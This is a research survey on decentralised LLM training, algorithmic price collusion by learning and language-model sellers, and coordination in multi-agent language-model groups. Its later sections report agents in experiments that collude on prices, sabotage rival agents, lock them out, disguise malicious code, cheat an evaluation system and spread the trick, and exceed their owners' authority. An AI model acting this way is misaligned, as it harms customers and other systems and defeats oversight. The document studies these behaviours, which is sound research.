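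In **Teutonic-I**, participants competed to improve the current best version of a model, called the champion, with no averaging between participants. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description published with the model, the competition lasted 70 days, and each challenger trained the champion further with any data and methods they liked. An automated test then compared the two models on the same passages of text, and the challenger's model replaced the champion only if its average loss was lower by a clear statistical margin. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 comparisons. The best version, the 191st champion, has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. However, the organisers have not documented the training data or said whether they checked it for test questions.

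| Run | Organiser | Who chose the training data | Who took part | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | The organiser | At least 70 IDs | Effect of sampled updates on loss |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | The organiser | 330 contributor nodes | Hardware, software and identity at entry |
| Teutonic-I | Teutonic, on Bittensor | Each challenger | Challengers in 2,163 duels | Loss of the whole model against the current best |

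Macrocosmos, another company on Bittensor, has made a still larger attempt. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, reported that an earlier competition there required every participant to have room for an entire model, and that its winner-takes-all rewards encouraged participants to hoard their models. The company has since used IOTA to begin training a model with 100 billion parameters, split into 16 stages that run on single GPUs around the world. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that training runs at roughly 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre, but calls it an early run.

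Models trained over the internet are still small by the standards of leading laboratories. Before Covenant-72B appeared, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimated that the largest of them had used about a thousandth of the computing used for leading centralised models. Multiplying parameters by training data suggests that Covenant-72B used only about 1.7 times as much computing as the largest internet-trained model in that comparison, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience.

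### Who made the model?

People who contribute to an open training run may not all be authors in the same sense. Covenant AI chose the architecture, the data and the training schedule. When progress stalled late in the run, its researchers changed a setting that controlled how far each round moved the model, and they later fine-tuned the finished model themselves. Participants mostly supplied computing power. If the model behaves badly because of the text it was trained on, the choice of text explains this better than the identity of whoever processed it.

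Pluralis also had more control than its description suggests. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party holds the full model. That was true of each outside contributor, but Pluralis could have assembled the whole model because it ran machines in all seven stages and saved regular copies of the parameters. Its machines also did all the averaging. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and depended on specific Pluralis nodes.

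Authorship is more widely spread in Teutonic-I, because the winning challengers chose what to teach the model. The organisers still set the architecture and the test, which rewarded only lower loss. If the final version gave dangerous medical advice, any of up to 191 winners might have introduced the problem, and their training data might be unknown. But if the organisers kept every champion, an investigator could test the middle one, then keep halving the part of the sequence left to search. Eight tests would be enough to find the version in which the problem first appeared, provided that it never went away again. With averaging, this search would not isolate one contributor, because each new version mixes the work of many.

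### One shared model or many interacting policies

In all these systems, many parties shape one model, whereas in multi-agent reinforcement learning the actions of many policies produce a joint outcome. An investigator trying to explain a shared model's mistake looks for the data or update that put it into the parameters. If robots collide, the investigator also has to work out how their separate actions combined.

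Both problems arise at once when several owners deploy copies of a model they trained together. Fifty hospitals using one federated model all run the same network, like the corridor robots, so they could all misread the same kind of scan in the same week.

In federated reinforcement learning, each agent learns in its own surroundings, and a server periodically averages the agents' policies or value estimates. If the agents also act in the same environment, the system is both federated and multi-agent. Language models can also be trained with decentralised reinforcement learning after pre-training, and Covenant AI's *Checkpoint One* describes a platform for this called Grail.

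Averaging can then erase a convention or impose one. Suppose two companies train fleets of corridor robots. The first fleet has learned to keep right and values right at 10 and left at 0, while the second has learned the reverse. If a server gives both fleets equal weight, every robot values each side at 5 and has no preference. If the first fleet has three times as much experience and the server weights the fleets by experience, the averages are 7.5 for right and 2.5 for left, and all the robots keep right. The second company could not explain why its robots had switched sides from its own training logs, which would show many successful passes on the left.

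## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Companies' programs can coordinate without sharing any parameters, and the best-studied case is pricing. Programs that competing sellers train separately can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, even though nobody programmed them to cooperate and they observe only each other's prices.

Earlier simulations had produced high prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) also examined the strategies behind such prices, because economists don't count high prices alone as collusion. Firms must also respond to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable.

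### The simulated market

Two firms sell similar products. In each period both set a price at the same moment, and customers buy one of the two products or neither. Firm i sells

qᵢ = e^((a − pᵢ)/μ) / (e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1)

where pᵢ is its price, a = 2 is the quality of each product, and μ = 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to customers. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the firm's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

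If the firms competed only once, both would charge about 1.47 in the Nash equilibrium and earn about 0.22 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn about 0.34 on each. Two separate firms would find it hard to keep prices at that level, because a firm that cut its price to 1.66 would earn 0.41 in that period, while its rival would earn only 0.20.

Each firm used a Q-learning program, which applied the update rule described earlier for games with changing states. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period. The program chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, so its table had 3,375 values (225 states × 15 prices). It observed its own profit but had no information about demand or costs.

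In period t, each program picked a random price with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise picked the price with the highest estimated value. In the main experiment β was 0.000004, so the programs chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods but only about 2% after a million. A run ended once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the profit gain:

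Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is the firms' average profit after training, πᴺ the profit at the competitive equilibrium and πᴹ the profit at the monopoly price. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly profit. Over 1,000 runs the average was 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per firm. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.90.

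With three firms the gain fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56. Human sellers in older laboratory experiments almost never kept prices high in groups of four, although some newer experiments have found levels similar to the programs'.

### The forced price cut

Programs might charge high prices only because they have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check this, Calvano and colleagues tested programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, and programs that ignore future profits, which punishment cannot deter. In both cases most of the profit gain disappeared.

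They then forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn the most against its rival's current price. Afterwards, both programs followed their learned strategies. The rival cut its price too, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, whether the forced cut was large or small. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically reduced the firm's discounted profits by 3–4%.

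The strategies varied widely from run to run. When the researchers paired trained programs with partners from other runs, the profit gain dropped to about 0.20. The new pairs then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The high price was largely a convention between particular partners, like the corridor robots' habit of keeping right.

### Sellers that take turns

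Real sellers rarely change prices at the same instant, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices. The programs sold identical products, all customers bought from the cheaper seller, and each program observed only its rival's current price.

With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of those reached the full monopoly profit. In these 241 runs, forcing one firm to cut its price set off a short price war that left that firm worse off.

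With 25 possible prices, the programs hardly ever reached an equilibrium. They usually settled into cycles, undercutting each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price. The same program always made this jump, and so earned less than its rival. Average profits still exceeded the competitive benchmark. Petrol prices often follow a similar sawtooth pattern.

### Too slow and too similar?

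*Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science*, disputes that these simulations reveal a practical danger. It finds that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. Under one of Calvano and colleagues' settings, training took 850,000 periods on average, or 97 years if prices changed every hour.

The paper also objects that the simulated competitors are too alike. They use the same algorithm with the same settings and price lists, start at the same moment, and keep using the algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule does better. The paper argues that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to be this well synchronised.

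In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) best answers the objection about speed. Frick kept Calvano and colleagues' market but used soft actor-critic, a method whose neural networks apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. Some runs reached collusive outcomes within 50,000 periods, which is a little under six years if prices are set hourly. After 50,000 periods, a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests.

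This evidence is weaker than it looks. The average profit gain was about 0.30, whereas choosing prices at random would give about 0.40. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of the tested price cuts were already unprofitable. The successful runs do show that programs can learn to punish price cuts faster than Q-learning allows, but most runs did not succeed.

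Two firms may run the same program because they bought it from the same vendor. Klein found similar results when the two programs learned at different speeds. Markets that mix different kinds of algorithm are a harder test, and the results for them conflict.

### Sellers with neural networks

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared Q-learning tables with two neural-network methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and the deep Q-network, which replaces the table of values with a network. Across several market models, the neural networks generally settled on prices closer to the Nash equilibrium than Q-learning tables did, and markets that mixed PPO with deep Q-networks were less prone to high prices. Neural-network sellers also quickly outperformed pre-trained Q-learning sellers.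 If firms adopt such methods, the early Q-learning experiments may overstate the danger.

However, knowing which algorithm a seller uses does not reliably predict how it will price. In Frick's simulations, PPO reached profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, the opposite of what Deng and colleagues found. It always charged high prices and did not punish a rival that undercut it. Such a policy is easy to exploit, so the high prices might not last against a competitor that looked for the best response. Until someone explains why the two sets of results differ, a regulator cannot assume that a seller using a neural network will compete.

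### Retaliation without deterrence

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, agree that Q-learning programs keep prices high but dispute that punishment is the reason. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the market used by Calvano and colleagues, then switched learning off. Forcing one program to cut its price for one period led to the familiar price war, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

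When one program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then recovered. The same pattern followed a forced price cut, so the response did not depend on whether the change would take the rival's customers or allow it to charge more too.

The recovery also does not show that the programs are enforcing anything. With learning off, each pair of programs is a fixed rule that turns the last two prices into the next two. There are only 225 combinations of prices, so the sequence must eventually repeat. In 914 pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or the same cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance.

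The programs also failed to respond to real threats. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with a scripted rival that kept its price high until the program undercut it, then switched permanently to the competitive price. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut the rival.

The most serious finding is that firms could often have earned more by departing from the strategies their programs had learned. The usual test forces one price cut and then returns control to the program's old strategy, so it can miss a better plan that anticipates the rival's reaction and might keep deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each rival with the rival's strategy held fixed, and it raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already playing a best response in only one pair. On this account, prices stay high because the programs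 stopped exploring before they found anything better.

This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' report that, in about half of their runs, both programs played best responses along their usual path of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only single price changes. But the 2020 paper describes comparing each program's final strategy with the best possible response to its rival's final strategy, which suggests a broader check. Differences in training explain only part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

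Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, partly defend the original reading. They copied a running market, forced a price cut in one copy and compared the two. A rival that only maximised its current profit would match 29–44% of a price cut. The Q-learning programs instead cut their prices by 1.3 times as much as the forced cut, and the firm that cut first lost money. Ordinary competition doesn't explain a reaction this strong. But Tran and Yu also tested only one-period cuts, so their result doesn't rule out a more profitable plan for undercutting rivals.

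Klein's results from a turn-taking market are a better reply. Klein calculated exact best responses, including plans that depart from the usual prices. Two-thirds of the runs with seven prices passed this stricter test, compared with almost none of the runs with 25. This fits the explanation that programs explore too little of a large table. Q-learning can therefore learn real deterrence in a very small market, but the evidence that it does so in larger ones is much weaker.

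Customers pay the high price in either case, but the remedy depends on why the price is high. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen programs from different runs, the average price premium fell by 80%. A new competitor or a software update could therefore break the pattern, at least until the programs learned a new one.

### High prices without threats

Some pricing programs ignore competitors' prices, so they cannot punish a rival. They estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, then choose the price that should earn the most. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) show in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that this method can lead to prices above the competitive level.

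Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells

100 − 10 × (its own price) + 5 × (its rival's price).

If its rival's price stays the same, a seller that raises its price by 1 loses 10 sales. If both prices happen to rise together by 1, each seller loses only 5. A program that uses only its own prices and sales data would then estimate its sales as 100 − 5p, where p is its price. The value of p that maximises p(100 − 5p) is 10, the price a monopolist owning both products would charge, while the competitive price is 6.67.

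The two prices don't have to move together at first. In the model Baek and colleagues studied, the sellers start by trying random prices independently. The researchers proved that if the sellers' average trial prices are similar and on the same side of the competitive price, their later adjustments move in the same direction and keep reinforcing the error. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages lead to high prices in this way.

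Sellers' pricing experiments can have a similar effect when they coincide. Klein describes a model by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which two sellers use the same rule to decide which price to test next. If demand is not too noisy, both get the same results and keep testing the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what would happen if it undercut the other. Klein cautions that a related mechanism in an older model broke down after minor changes to the payoffs.

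Differences in speed may also be enough to keep prices high. Brown and MacKay, whose work Klein also reviews, showed mathematically that prices rise when one firm's software reacts faster than the other's, because the slower firm becomes a price leader and the faster one follows. A forced-cut test looks for learned punishment, so it could miss the cause of high prices in any of these markets.

### Petrol stations and rented flats

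The most direct field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. In local markets with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. According to Klein, an early version of the study put the average rise at 28%.

Software that only helped a station estimate demand or cut costs should also have raised margins for a single adopter, so this pattern points to an effect on competition. It doesn't show what the programs were doing, because the researchers inferred which stations had adopted software from changes in their pricing behaviour and did not examine the software itself.

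Margins rose gradually over about two years, which looks like learning. But Frick notes that prices changed about once an hour, so a program would have had only about 17,500 periods to learn from in two years. That is far fewer than Q-learning needs and about a third of the number Frick's faster method used. The stations' programs may have learned more efficiently, been trained in advance, or raised prices in one of the ways that don't require punishment.

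Evidence from other markets is less direct. Calvano and colleagues cite a study that found that more than a third of the sellers of about 1,600 popular Amazon products had automated their pricing by 2015. Klein adds that these sellers tended to charge more, but the study did not show that the software caused the higher prices.

Baek and colleagues simulated landlords in Greater Boston, using demand estimates and a market structure from a study by Calder-Wang and Kim. Programs that ignored competitors' rents again raised prices across a wide range of starting conditions. But the simulation assumed that the observed rents were competitive, so it cannot show whether tenants in Boston were overcharged.

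### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without experimenting first, so the objection about slow learning largely does not apply. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four language models set prices for 200 periods in a four-seller version of Calvano and colleagues' market. Each model received a table of recent prices and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The sellers could not communicate.

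When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain depended heavily on which one it was:

| Model used by all four sellers | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano's prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so high that lost sales outweighed the extra earned on each sale. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

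Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Compared with single-model markets of the same models, profits tended to be higher in mixed markets that included Gemini and lower in those that included Claude. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini did most to raise the price, but DeepSeek and Claude undercut it slightly and earned more.

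High profits are again weak evidence of a seller's strategy. Tran and Yu tested nine language models as sellers, without training them, and found that only one punished price cuts. Several seemed to anchor their prices to the numbers in their instructions. Multiplying every price and cost by ten should make no difference to a strategic seller, but it changed how competitively these models priced. Most of the models that wrote about price wars never started one, so an investigator should not treat their written plans as proof of what they would do.

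Tran and Yu also trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning. Copies trained against a rival that imitated their last price learned to charge high prices and never to punish price cuts. Some copies trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its cuts. Both kinds of seller earned almost the full monopoly profit when they met copies of themselves. Only the sellers that matched cuts made undercutting unprofitable, and only when the cut was large. A regulator could not tell the two kinds apart by their prices and profits.

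### Why competition law fits badly

Klein, drawing on work by the economist Joseph Harrington, describes human price-fixing as a sequence in which competitors communicate, they adopt a joint strategy, and prices rise. Courts focus on the communication because the strategy is in the managers' heads and high prices can have innocent causes. In the United States, the main law against price-fixing requires a "contract, combination or conspiracy". The EU's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers agreements and "concerted practices".

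Separately trained programs can keep prices high without communicating. Calvano and colleagues point out that their programs left no trace of concerted action. Without an agreement between people, a court may be unable to treat the high prices as an offence, even if it can see that customers were harmed.

Investigators can examine a pricing program's strategy in ways they cannot examine a manager's. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show that such tests need care, because a price war after a forced price cut does not by itself prove deterrence.

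Lawmakers could regulate the programs instead, but a simple rule may backfire. A ban on using competitors' prices would have prevented the programs in Klein's market from colluding. However, the programs that Baek and colleagues studied raised prices because they ignored competitors. It is also unclear whom to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, the seller that led prices upwards was not the one that gained most from the increase.

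### Shared software and the RealPage cases

Most legal action so far concerns closer links between firms than the simulations assume.

| Situation | Link between the firms | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Firms agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Their own communications | An ordinary cartel |
| Firms take prices from one vendor's software | The vendor, and any data it pools | Depends on the data and on what the firms knew or agreed |
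| Each firm's own program learns to keep prices high | Only the prices they observe | Often no agreement to prosecute |

Klein describes cases in which online poster sellers in the United States and Britain used algorithms to coordinate their prices. These cases belong in the first row because people arranged the coordination.

RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software to landlords, belongs in the second category. Tenants accused RealPage and some landlords of conspiring to inflate rents across the country. The defendants who settled deny any wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices. The official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, describes a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented homes covered by the software between October 2018 and November 2025.

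Strupp (2026) reported on November 3, in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, that a federal court had approved the settlement. The parties settled without a ruling on who was right, so the case sets no precedent on when shared pricing software amounts to a conspiracy. One legal expert described the outcome as "not the final word necessarily" for algorithmic pricing litigation.

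Government cases have produced more settlements. RealPage settled with the federal government and argued that the settlement made a group of states' claims moot. The states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, as Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports. The District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

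New state laws also focus on shared software. California's AB 325, passed in 2025, prohibits firms from using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an illegal agreement, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. A New York law passed the same year restricts software that pools data from several landlords and recommends rents.

In the Eturas case of 2016, travel agencies in Lithuania used a common booking system whose operator had announced a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the announcement could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it.

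An investigator in such a case can look for licences, data transfers and messages. Two firms that each trained a program on public prices would leave none of these. Neither the new state laws nor the Eturas ruling clearly covers such firms.

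## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Separately trained pricing programs have to find a joint pattern by trial and error. Agents that run the same language model can match each other on their first move, because one trained network produces all their choices. This can happen even if nobody trained them for the task or told them about each other. The corridor robots also shared a network, but their training had rewarded them for getting past each other.

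### Matching choices without contact

Suppose two agents that cannot communicate each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random guesses would match 1% of the time. If both agents run the same model, and it answers 50 60% of the time, they match at least 36% of the time. For a given model and question, the two answers are independent random draws. The agents are linked because changing the question or updating the model shifts both agents' answers in the same way.

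Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on games of this kind, including multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models agreed with each other more than people did when told only to pick an answer. But people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions when told to coordinate, apparently because they converged on culturally familiar answers that the models missed. Models from the same family agreed much more than mixed groups did. Longer reasoning did not help. One model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list. This was a poor way to coordinate because the researchers had shuffled the options.

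*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that two copies of one model tend to choose the same action both in games that reward matching and in games that reward taking different roles, where this similarity is a handicap. Copies with identical information have no basis for deciding which of them takes which role, so a developer may need to supply one, such as a different number for each agent.

Knowing about the similarity can also change what agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate, since defecting would probably mean that both defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that language-model agents typically defect in such games, but that information about how similar their partner is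 can lead them to cooperate. If the two agents were competing sellers, that cooperation would mean higher prices for their customers.

Models from different companies can also give similar answers, although researchers dispute how similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that many models converge in their answers to open-ended questions, and used metaphors about time as its main example. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave a similar prompt to 15 models from three companies, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested, and the original study had not measured how much people's answers vary. Models from different companies can therefore converge strongly on one answer, but it is unclear how often they do.

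An experimenter can partly distinguish coordination that comes from a shared model, from messages or from a learned convention. Agents that match because they share a model do so from the first move. If they are coordinating through messages, altering the messages should change their behaviour. A learned convention takes repeated encounters to form and may differ when the experiment is run again.

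### Conventions from repeated encounters

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; journal version 2025) used a naming game to study conventions in groups of 24 agents that all ran the same model. At each step, a program drew two agents at random and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent received a record of its last five encounters, but the prompt never mentioned a wider group, so no agent had a reason to aim for general agreement.

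Groups of all four models tested nevertheless settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents did so too. When the list contained the whole alphabet, the groups settled on A. Individual agents overwhelmingly chose A before interacting with any others, so the shared model is enough to explain that result.

Groups also developed preferences that their members had not started with. With no record of past encounters, agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time and Q 49.2%, too close to even to count as a preference. By their third encounter they chose M 56.3% of the time, and the lead then reinforced itself as more agents met partners who used M.

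The imbalance came from how the model responded to mismatches. Agents nearly always repeated a choice that had just matched, and usually switched after a mismatch. After two mismatches in a row, an agent whose latest partner had played M switched to M 85% of the time, but one whose latest partner had played Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. This bias was present in individual agents, and testing them singly with invented histories could reveal it, although testing them with an empty memory could not.

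The researchers also added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the size of a group affects which of two words it settles on. Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups. The words had social meanings, such as "White" and "African". Single GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between those two, but the chance that a group would settle on "African" rose from 60% with three agents to 72% with ten, 98% with 100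 and practically 100% with 1,000.

Interaction sometimes reversed the preference agents showed individually. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". A developer who tested one agent, or a group of three, would have predicted the wrong outcome.

These games are very different from real deployments. Every agent in a group runs the same model, meets partners at random and chooses between words that have no use outside the game. The nearest practical equivalent may be coding agents settling on names and formats in a shared project, though the existing code would also influence their choices.

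### A thousand agents following the majority

In the naming game, agents learn about the group one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead gave each agent a list of everyone's current choices. Every agent started with one of two arbitrary options. A program then picked one agent at a time to see the list and choose again. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

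For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first option roughly followed

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. If 60% of the agents hold the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, while one with β = 2 picks the first option 69% of the time, which enlarges the majority for the next agent.

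The same equation describes how atoms align in a simple model of a magnet, and physicists know when that model becomes orderly. A group of N agents agrees quickly if β is above roughly ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Groups of 50 agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, but in none with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could agree. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence for the largest estimate is thin, since the preprint reports only one full run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers measured β in groups of up to 1,000 and found no limit.

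Size had the opposite effect in the naming game, where larger groups became more predictable. Flint and colleagues point out that agents in the naming game learn only from individual partners, while these agents receive information about the whole group. A developer therefore cannot assume that adding agents makes agreement easier or harder.

The thousand-agent study resembles deployed systems even less than the naming game does, because the agents' choice has no consequences. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that following the majority is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

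A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), tested groups of 50 agents on real issues, so that an agent could have a preference of its own. When the agents started evenly split on a question about classifying people by gender or sex, groups running Gemma 3 27B always moved to the same side. When 90% of the agents started on the other side, almost every group stayed there. Groups running the same model always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the initial split.

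Adding 35 agents with a fixed opinion on the first question to a group of 50 reversed the group's opinion, which stayed reversed after they left. The paper describes such attackers as few, but 35 is a lot for a group of that size. It also uses "misalignment" to mean only that a group ended up with an opinion opposed to its usual preference, and the agents only stated their opinions and didn't act on them.

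### Anthropic's experiments with working agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) comes closer to real use, because many of its agents had their own computers and worked on shared code. In one experiment, 30 agents running the same model came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, named "mvp-game-loop".

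In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system that could handle only a few. They all tried to get ahead by resubmitting requests automatically, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This might have worked for any one agent if the others had not done the same. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

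Similar behaviour can spread from agent to agent. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to cheat the evaluation system, and the trick spread through a shared library and later through direct messages. Some agents did not use the trick at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others challenged the cheating. An investigator could look for a first case and a trail of messages in this experiment, whereas the 18 matching branch names may have had no single origin.

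Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each with the same wholesale cost and an instruction to maximise its own profit. Sellers given a private channel began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

Anthropic calls both cases collusion, but the evidence for the second is weaker, because sellers of the same product would also match each other's prices if competition had driven them down to cost. The game also left out customers, changing costs and the law, all of which real sellers would face.

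In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting jobs on a shared machine. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With every model tested, agents came to treat the others as saboteurs and began sabotaging them in return. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

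The endings differed by model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent ended the conflict by locking out the others or the conflict never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. Even in runs that ended peacefully, some Mythos agents first locked out their rivals and later restored their access.

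The copies came into conflict despite sharing a model, because they had different instructions. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had observed in real use, so the situation is realistic. But the researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the results can't be used to estimate how often it would arise in practice.

### When groups coordinate badly

Similar agents can still work together poorly. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, the results were bad whether or not the prompt assigned roles or a chief executive. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both groups merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only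 the Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files as each other and still merged most of their changes.

Groups also often failed to pool what their members knew. In a test with four agents, the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but the agents' private facts, when combined, favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

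In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number when none of them preferred any particular number. Even on this simple task, groups often failed to reach a valid agreement, mostly because discussions stalled or ran out of time, and larger groups did worse. This is consistent with the thousand-agent result, because agreeing on a number through rounds of messages is harder than choosing between two options after seeing all the votes.

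*Agents of Chaos* examines conditions closer to deployment, with eleven case studies of agents using real tools in a live environment. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, got stuck in loops and passed on damaging claims about others. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, and it never properly checked that the information was gone. These case studies cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

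### Organisations of agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. In ten tasks, based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against real companies, a consultancy of agents wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted to lend more profitably. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

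Other language models graded the consultancy proposals for business value and for ethics, judged by how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. With Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a seven-point scale. Excluding refusals, which earned full marks and were more common among single agents, reduced the ethics gap to 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also found the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average score of 0.38, against 0.72 for single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

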